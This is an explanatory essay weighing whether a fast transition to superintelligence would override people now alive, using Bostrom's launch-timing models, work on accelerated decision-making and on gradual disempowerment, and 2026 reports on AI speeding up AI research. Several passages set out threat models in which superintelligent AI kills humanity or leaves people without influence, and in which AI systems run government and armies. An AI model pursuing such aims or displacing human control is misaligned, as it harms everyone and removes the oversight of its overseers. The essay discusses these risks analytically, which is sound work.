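# Whether a rapid transition to superintelligence would disregard the interests of people alive

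## What the question asks

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If it arrives within a few years, most people alive today will live to see it. Superhuman medical research might stop ageing, so that a woman of fifty could live several more centuries instead of three or four decades. The same systems might kill her along with everyone else, if they pursue aims incompatible with human survival. Or she might live on in good health while a company, a government or the AI systems themselves decide the world's future without consulting her. She cannot opt out of the risk, because a system powerful enough to do any of this would affect people everywhere, whichever country launched it.

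The question is whether a rapid transition to superintelligence would disregard the interests of people alive today. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how likely superintelligence is to kill people. Much of the rest is about which interests count, and whether someone who benefits from a decision can still complain that nobody consulted them.

### The transition and its risks

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagine cheap, generally intelligent machines that could do almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might quickly build better ones. They expect medicine, energy and much else to advance far faster than people are used to, though they assume this rather than argue for it.

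A rapid transition is a move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years. Laws and institutions usually change more slowly than that. A country that elects a parliament every five years might hold one election or none during such a transition.

Writers on timing often use "launch" to mean the moment when people put superintelligence into full use. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) concedes that there may be no such moment and that a long series of advances and deployments is quite possible, but he assumes a single launch because it makes the trade-offs easier to see. The catastrophe probability, often written P(doom), is the chance that launch kills everyone. In a footnote, Bostrom defines it more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. Under that definition, a 10 per cent chance of losing all eight billion people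 gives the same figure as a certainty of losing 800 million.

On either reading, P(doom) counts only deaths. It leaves out disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence over society, with or without deaths. For example, AI systems could run the economy, the armed forces and most of government while people live comfortably but can no longer change anything important by voting, striking, spending or protesting. If nobody died, this outcome would add nothing to P(doom). A forecaster can therefore put P(doom) at 2 per cent and still think that humans will probably lose control of their future.

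### Living longer and getting what one wants

A person's welfare interests are her stake in living longer and better, whatever else she wants. Her preference interests are her stake in getting what she wants for herself, for her children and for the world after her death. The same choices usually serve both, but the best time for superintelligence to arrive can be different for each.

Suppose that launching superintelligence in five years carries a 30 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that launching it in twenty-five years, after much more safety work, carries a 5 per cent risk. An eighty-year-old grandmother has a 60 per cent chance of living another five years and practically no chance of living another twenty-five. The early launch gives her a 42 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.7) of surviving into a world that can restore her health, and the late launch gives her almost none. Her eight-year-old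 grandson has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the early launch and a 95 per cent chance of surviving the late one, ignoring the small chance that something else kills him first. Her welfare interests strongly favour the early launch. She understands the figures but asks for the later date because she cares more about her grandson.

Bostrom uses nearly the same case, without the numbers, and handles it by widening a person's prudential interests to include the welfare of people she strongly cares about. Whether this is right depends on what makes a life go well. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), desire-satisfaction theories hold that what is good for a person is the actual fulfilment of her desires, not the feeling of fulfilment; someone who wants to have climbed Everest does not want merely to believe that she did. If that holds for every desire,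 a person's welfare is the same thing as the satisfaction of her preferences, and the grandson's survival benefits his grandmother even if she dies before the launch and never learns of it.

Many philosophers find this too generous. Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's well-known example of wishing that a sick stranger would recover. It is hard to believe that the stranger's recovery, by itself, made Parfit's own life go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* similarly warns that a friend's well-being may be closely bound up with yours without being part of it. The economist Amartya Sen drew a more general distinction in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*. He treats a person's well-being and her agency as two perspectives on her, and holds that neither can absorb the other.

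Sen's approach suits the grandmother best. A single total for her interests would hide that she knowingly gives up one thing for another, and would let a planner claim to have served her by giving her the early launch she argued against. Keeping her interests separate also matters in practice, because years of life and their quality are much easier to model than hopes for a grandchild.

Preference interests also differ from answers to an opinion poll. Bostrom lists several reasons why people's stated views may not match what would be best for their own prospects. They may hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is, care about future generations, hope for profit or glory, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable. Someone who opposes a fast launch because she puts the risk at 50 per cent might favour it if she came to believe that the risk was 1 per cent,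 even though her underlying wishes had not changed.

### Whether possible people count

Philosophers disagree about whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist whatever we do, and creating new people has no weight. On an impersonal view, all possible future lives count, including those of people who will exist only if we act in a certain way.

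A toy world with ten inhabitants is enough to show the difference. Assume that every year of life in it is equally good.

| | Ten people alive now | People born later | Total years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 500 more years each (5,000) | none | 5,000 |
| Outcome B | 40 more years each (400) | 1,000 people, 80 years each (80,000) | 80,400 |

Someone with a person-affecting view prefers A, because only the ten people alive count, and they get 5,000 years instead of 400. Someone with an impersonal view who adds up all the years prefers B, because its total is sixteen times larger.

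The difference between the two readings of P(doom) also matters here if later generations count. A certain loss of one person in ten and a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone involve the same expected number of deaths among people now alive, so an adviser who counts only those deaths has no reason to prefer either. An adviser who also counts later generations will think the chance of losing everyone is much worse, because the certain loss leaves nine-tenths of humanity alive to continue the species.

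Philosophers draw the boundary of the person-affecting view in different places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the basic intuition as the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Bostrom's timing models cover only people who exist now. Even the version that includes future people faces a problem, which Parfit illustrated with a community that uses up its resources. Life is slightly better for about two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. But the policy also changes who has children with whom, and when, so the people who live in the bad centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet it looks plainly wrong. Most philosophers have concluded that one of the conflicting intuitions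 must be rejected, and they most often reject the person-affecting one.

The date of superintelligence has the same feature. A launch in 2030 and a launch in 2060 would lead to different marriages and conceptions, and in time to a wholly different population, so another date would have been better for hardly anyone born long after a badly timed launch. The impersonal view also has an awkward consequence, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Those who simply add up welfare must prefer a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one that flourishes.

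The ten people in the table may also want descendants, or may just want humanity to continue. If so, outcome A gives them very long lives but denies them something they care about. Someone who takes a person-affecting view and counts preferences as well as welfare can therefore give weight to the distant future, though only as much as people alive give it.

### Three ways of disregarding people

Killing people is the most obvious way to disregard their interests. It ends their welfare interests and defeats most of what they wanted, though others can still carry out some of their wishes.

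An outcome that leaves people alive but without influence is harder to judge. They might be healthier and richer than anyone today, so the outcome could score very well on a measure of length and quality of life. But they would have lost something if they wanted a part in running their society, and they would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever or whatever held power. Being comfortable at the start would guarantee little about how they lived later, because they would have no means of objecting if their treatment changed.

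One can also benefit people by deciding for them. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose a surgeon successfully performs such an operation on a conscious, competent patient without asking him. The patient gains decades of life but still has a legitimate complaint. If an AI company launched a superintelligence on its own authority and cured every disease, eight billion people would have the same complaint.

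A slow transition can also disregard people in this way. A government that banned superintelligence for fifty years would decide for a dying man who wanted to take the risk, just as a company that launched it next year would decide for a grandmother who wanted to wait. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early date than the young and comfortable do. Any date will go against someone's wishes, so the complaint has to be about how the decision was made and whether the people it went against had a say in it.

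### The positions and where they part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that a rush to superintelligence would override the interests of people alive by killing them. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's companion site, they reject the idea that humanity must gamble on superintelligence now or lose its benefits for good. Haggstrom also opposes acceleration in *Full speed ahead*. He is 58 and counts an AI catastrophe among the threats to his reaching 65. A milder version of this position is that events would move too fast for the courts, elections and treaties through which people ordinarily get a say.

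Bostrom takes the opposite side, counting only the interests of people alive now. He argues that they do best if superintelligence comes fairly soon, even at considerable risk, because ageing and disease will otherwise kill them. But in a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors bear on which date would be best all things considered.

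Others think the consent and wider preferences of people alive must decide the question. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. The commenter added that Bostrom's analysis, which compares developing superintelligence to surgery, leaves the patient's own preferences out of the decision to operate.

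The remaining position, which follows directly from an impersonal view, is that people alive now deserve no special weight. Bostrom himself argued along these lines in a 2003 essay on "astronomical waste", showing that even a very long delay could in theory be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

These positions differ on four points, one of which is whether a superintelligence with its own aims would spare people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill the same people a faster cure for ageing was supposed to save. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that everyone would die. If he is right, the risk of death is lower than the risk of losing control of the superintelligence.

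They also differ on which outcomes would preserve the interests of people alive. A long and pleasant life without influence would preserve a person's interests if those are measured by welfare, but might not if they are measured by preferences.

People would also die during a delay. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Anyone deciding whether to wait has to weigh these deaths against how much another year of safety work would reduce the risk, and Bostrom's models have to assume a figure for that reduction.

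The last point is how much any one person can affect the transition. Bostrom writes about timing as if the world could set the launch date, but says that in reality nobody fully controls it. An engineer at a leading AI company, a legislator and a retired teacher could agree on the ideal date and still have quite different reasons to act, because some could do much more than others to bring it about.

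## The case that a fast transition would override people alive

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would override people by killing them. Someone who expects it to spare people can still object to a rapid transition, because it could settle how people live before most of them had any say, even if AI systems did exactly what their developers intended. Parliaments, courts and agencies keep fixed schedules and would fall behind, so a few developers would make decisions that those bodies normally make. Everyone else would lose bargaining power as companies and governments stopped needing their work, and some of the early decisions would be very hard to reverse.

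### Fixed schedules

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would have happened if all the discoveries and political changes of the century after 1925 had come within ten years. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been given only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

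If technological change sped up tenfold, people would have less time to respond to each development, because they would not think, learn or negotiate any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Formal procedures would have the same problem. A four-year term of office would contain forty years of change at the usual rate, as if Americans had elected a president in 1984 and next voted in 2024.

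Short delays would also let more change go by. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be why its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. If change came ten times faster, 15 days would bring five months' worth of change at today's pace. An agency could keep up by dropping the notice period, but then outsiders would lose the time they use to read the evidence and object.

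Superintelligent advisers could help officials keep up, but officials would still have to understand and trust the advice. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. They claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep pace with such fast progress, but do not claim that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

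### Few people decide

If legislatures have not decided what AI systems should aim at, who may use them and when to release them, the companies that develop the systems will. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI system instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. Its developer can use the model specification, the document that sets out how its systems should behave, to decide how confident the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before refusing it. Most citizens would expect a court or a legislature to make that decision.

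Company leaders also have competing plans for superintelligence. SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025) reprints a letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, calls its purpose an open question. He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He says others in the industry want to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity live on a dole of its output. These plans would affect people who now live on a wage very differently. Zuckerberg's would give individuals more control, but Meta would still decide how to build the systems and which to publish.

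Outsiders may not know that there is a decision to make. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, unreleased internal models were speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic also had the right to redact the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave legislators unable to check METR's conclusions.

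In a fast transition, several generations of models could pass before journalists, regulators and courts had finished examining one, whereas a slower pace would give them years for each. The people in charge at the start would also tend to stay in charge, since politicians and chief executives typically serve for years. AI researchers can now refuse to work for a company that behaves recklessly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to lose most of this power once AI systems can do their research.

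### Loss of bargaining power

The same could happen to almost everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence economies and governments partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because companies and governments cannot function without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

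In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, strikes would no longer cause much trouble, and workers without some other income could not buy much.

Paying taxes gives people influence over their government, because a state that taxes their earnings has reason to educate them, keep them productive and listen to their demands. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with rentier states, which are funded largely by oil revenue or similar income. Citizens of these states tend to take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in much the same position.

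Rulers also need people to staff the army and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the people it recruits from risks a coup. An automated force would remove this check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they spread.

Suppose a government cancels an election. Today a general strike could halt the economy and cut tax receipts, and some soldiers might refuse to clear protesters from the streets. If AI systems did the work, produced the taxable profits and guarded the streets, the same strike and protests could do the government little harm. People might still be better off than their grandparents, perhaps because the state paid everyone a generous income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments would add to the government's power, because people would depend on the state when it no longer needed them.

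All of this could also happen in a slow transition, but a rapid one gives people less time to use the power they still have to obtain lasting protections. They might also have little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so workers would feel secure shortly before they lost their leverage.

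### Decisions that are hard to reverse

A later parliament can usually repeal a bad law, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI could make early decisions harder to reverse. Officials and soldiers sometimes turn against a regime, but AI systems trained to be loyal might never do so, and the regime could copy them unchanged. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. Whoever first settled other star systems might keep them for good, because such systems seem easier to defend than to attack.

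Some of these decisions could come before superintelligence. A small group might use less advanced AI to seize control of a country or a leading company. People could not then expect a later, more capable system to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. Similarly, almost all citizens of a country may now oppose letting a tiny group take over the government, but those who later expect to belong to that group will resist any limits on it. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, so a rapid transition could be over before they were agreed.

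Permanence would matter more to people alive now than it did to earlier generations if superintelligence also stopped ageing. A woman who expects to live another thirty years can suffer under a bad constitution for thirty years at most, but if she could live another five hundred, she and any children she had would have to live under it for all that time.

### How fast the transition is

This case assumes that the transition will be fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on how much research people and AI systems can do together. The human contribution grows by about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025 they estimated that the AI contribution was growing about 25-fold a year, because companies were acquiring more chips and running models more efficiently. This growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of research. Once AI does as much as humans, total research effort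 begins to grow at roughly the AI rate.

In their model, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative projection for the decade after AI matches human researchers is a ten-million-fold increase. Even if that projection were a thousand times too high, it would still meet the 10,000-fold requirement. The main uncertainty is whether and when AI systems will do nearly all the intellectual work of research.

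Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems are getting closer to automating AI research. In early 2025 the length of the tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at about four months. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution.

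Anthropic nevertheless reported in August that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR to check this. METR found that since October 2025 the models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall estimate was also about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though much of the support for the 80 per cent figure is redacted.

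Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Even a large gain for individual researchers could merely double overall progress. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance does not itself supply more chips or data, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first.

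Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Whether it will compound is the subject of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also make AI systems more capable, and these then help with the research. Let *a* be the percentage change in the pace of improvement when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from more capable AI. Let *b* be the percentage gain in AI capabilities from the same 1 per cent, and *c* the percentage change in the pace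 of improvement from a 1 per cent gain in capabilities. Progress speeds up without any additional staff or computing power if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 1, the total is 0.9, and the growth rate gradually falls unless the company adds staff or chips. If *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and growth keeps accelerating until something else limits it, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments.

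Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent. They stress that the data are poor and that the gain seems to be growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is compatible with METR's, because Anthropic's progress doubled while the company was still adding computing power, and the 15 per cent threshold is for a case where computing power stops growing.

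Neither result measures how fast the rest of society is changing. AI systems could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work, and regulation could slow their use. The scenario of forty years of change in one term of office assumes that technology in general advances ten times faster. METR found only that one company's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before. Even at that rate, a four-year term would contain eight years of AI progress, which would strain a legislature that takes several years to pass a major law.

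Many experts also expect a long wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey predates METR's report and used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But a transition that starts in 2050 could still be rapid, so the forecast matters mainly for how many people now alive would live to see it.

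Some people in the industry think the transition has nearly begun. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his warning that nearly every field could advance "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". Wang has direct knowledge of the technology, but part of his evidence is a claim that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Common Dreams reported that the proof remained unverified, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described the hypothesis as unsolved.

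Wang opposes handing society over to AI and says that the industry can still change course. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a follow-up post in which he added that Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of speeding up self-improvement. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or ask governments to intervene. Fithian wrote that broad public deliberation "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands".

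### Earlier technologies

Nobody held a referendum on the printing press or the car. Governments regulated them after they appeared, and few people now think the inventors wronged the people of their time by not consulting them first. An essay in Persuasion opposing a treaty to ban superintelligence lists many precedents, from railways and aviation to nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. It recommends handling AI the same way, with clear government standards and procedures that keep companies' costs low.

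Railways could be regulated after they were built because people still had the power to demand it. The railways needed workers, who could strike, and passengers, who could vote. As Kulveit and colleagues note, earlier machines made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI could replace people in nearly all intellectual work, they might lose that power, so they would need to have their say before then. If AI turns out to need human judgement at important points, which Cunningham and colleagues consider a possible bottleneck, people will keep more of their power and the comparison with railways will be much stronger.

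The atomic bomb is a harder case for either side. A small circle of leaders and scientists decided in secret to build it, and it has threatened everyone since, even though states still depended on their citizens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on the historian Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, where people still have to decide whether to go through. Governments have had eight decades to negotiate over nuclear weapons since they were first used. A rapid transition to superintelligence could leave them a few months between its invention and its widespread use.

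### What speed adds

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow transition can also deprive people of influence. A company may replace its staff because its competitors have, and a ministry may automate its offices to save money. No AI system has to seize power, and no single step is alarming enough to provoke much opposition. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar danger if advances are too modest to persuade people that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a warning sign, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

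Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment are too passive because they describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which people notice and fight back. He points to bank runs, where customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who believe AI is taking away their influence may organise and change what happens, whether or not they are right. Members of the US Congress have already responded to Wang's statement by calling for a pause and a ban.

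Jedlička argues from history and social theory and does not estimate how often such resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken people's ability to resist. They think people could fail even with decades to act.

The remaining, narrower claim is that a rapid transition gives ordinary people less time between the first clear signs of trouble and losing the power to insist on a remedy. It need not override them if they have already settled who controls AI and how they can remove those in charge, and even a slow transition may override people who never use the time they have.

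For people worried about being overridden, the peak speed of change matters more than its start date. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss safety testing before release, which could slow the fastest period but would probably need international agreement. They also suggest starting sooner, because finding better algorithms now, while computing power still limits their use, would leave fewer easy gains to cause a sudden jump later. This could backfire if AI research is already close to the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues describe, because better algorithms might then set off the rapid acceleration that starting sooner was meant to prevent.

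## The case that people alive gain from speed

A rapid transition might let someone live far longer than she otherwise would, even if she loses her influence over the future. Bostrom's case for speed rests on that possibility. He argues that people who care about their own survival should tolerate a high risk of catastrophe, and that they usually have reason to wait only a short time for that risk to fall.

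Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the person-affecting view favours speed, but most work on timing has taken the impersonal view. As Bostrom summarises it, a 2021 model by Binder compares the dangers that build up while the world waits with the one-off danger of the launch. In that model, the world should keep waiting until the proportional rate at which safety improves falls to the level of the background danger. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. His answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra income does.

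### Launch now or never

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player would be safe if he put the gun down. Bostrom prefers his surgery analogy because the patient, who has advanced heart disease, can expect to live only several more months without the operation.

His simplest model puts numbers on this choice. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence today has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

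(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The threshold is so high because the 1,400 years that people could expect to live with superintelligence are 35 times the 40 they could expect without it. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now. Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

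A gamble can raise life expectancy and still be unattractive. Launching superintelligence today with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone at once would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56. When another commenter took the model to justify a 97 per cent risk, Bostrom replied that calling that level "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the model leaves out how benefits are distributed and whether later years are worth as much as earlier ones.

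Bostrom assumes in his models that everyone gets the new medicine. Suppose instead that only one person in ten got it and everyone else lived as long as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would still be 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would be running that risk for no extra years.

### How long to wait

Developers can usually delay launching superintelligence, just as a patient can put off an operation in the hope that surgeons will get better at it, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom uses his second model to find the delay that gives people alive the most years of life.

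Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. A life expectancy of 40 years gives *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and 1,400 years gives *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Let *p*₀ be the catastrophe probability if launch happened today. Safety work lowers it at a steady rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is 0.105. The number of years an average person can expect from a launch at time *t* is then

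E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first part counts the years she lives before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds, and then by 1,400 years. The total is largest when

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

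If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months when the starting risk is 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it is 50 per cent. In the second case, an average person can expect 700 more years of life if superintelligence is launched today, and about 910 if it is launched after 9.4 years. Waiting thirty years would reduce the risk to about 2 per cent, but she could expect only about 670 more years, because more than half the people now alive would have died by then.

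Setting *t** to zero gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With these figures it is about 19 per cent. The starting risk *p*₀ does not appear in the expression, so it affects only how long people have to wait to reach that level. At a risk of 50 per cent, another year of safety work cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay also lowers the share who survive by 1.25 points. At a risk of 19 per cent, the gain and the loss are both about 2 points, so waiting longer no longer helps.

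Under the model in Bostrom's forum post, the recommended delay gets shorter as the risk falls. A three-year delay becomes a two-year delay after a year, and launch comes when the risk falls to the threshold. A commenter worried that the delay would never end, since people consulting the model next year would also have about 40 years left, but this overlooks the fall in risk.

The table gives the threshold and the best delay for several rates of safety progress. The delays are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formula.

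| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, launching early is often better when progress in reducing the risk is slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon finished. A delay of a decade or more is best only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. The model takes the rate at which the risk falls as given, but the actual rate is an empirical question.

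If people would live for a very long time after launch, exactly how long hardly affects the best time to launch. If they could live for ever, the threshold at 10 per cent progress would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. But if superintelligence added just 20 years, the threshold would fall to about 6 per cent, and someone facing a starting risk of 50 per cent should wait nearly 20 years instead of nine. Much of the case for speed therefore depends on superintelligence stopping ageing soon after launch.

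The best date also matters less than the precise figures suggest. A commenter who rebuilt the model considered a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then eight months, which gives people about 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting eleven years would lower that by a tenth, to about 1,008, but would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19 per cent to about 6.

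### Time, quality and nerve

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life next year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists model this with a discount rate. At an annual rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a decade from now counts for about a quarter less than a year of life today. Bostrom uses the rate only to represent this impatience, since his model already accounts for the chance of dying before then.

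At a discount rate of 3 per cent, Bostrom's formulas make the 1,400 years of life people could gain worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years they would risk worth about 18. If the risk never fell, launching would then be worthwhile only at a risk below about 44 per cent, rather than 97 per cent without discounting. Discounting also favours waiting longer for safety work. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

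Better lives after launch, by contrast, shorten the delay. Bostrom counts quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year of excellent life can count for more than an ordinary year. If life after launch is twice as good as life now, that 29-year delay disappears again. At 10 per cent progress, the delay from a 50 per cent starting risk falls from 11.3 years to 6.7.

Even an unimaginably good future would not always justify launching at once. The better that future would be, the less a person cares about the years before launch and the more she cares about her chance of reaching the years after it. Waiting can still raise that chance. At 10 per cent progress and a 3 per cent discount rate, a person facing a 50 per cent risk should wait more than three years, however good life afterwards would be.

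Greater impatience can lengthen or shorten the delay. If life would be no better after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the delay in this case from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life would be twice as good, the same increase shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

In the models described so far, a 1,400-year life is exactly 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Most people would probably disagree, since, as Bostrom observes, few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore adds diminishing returns, so that ten more years are worth less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. Studies in health economics suggest that the value people put on a span of life is roughly proportional to its length raised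 to the power 0.74, and he uses this figure.

| Model | Delay at 20% risk, 10% progress | Delay at 50% risk, 10% progress | Delay at 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none |
| And diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

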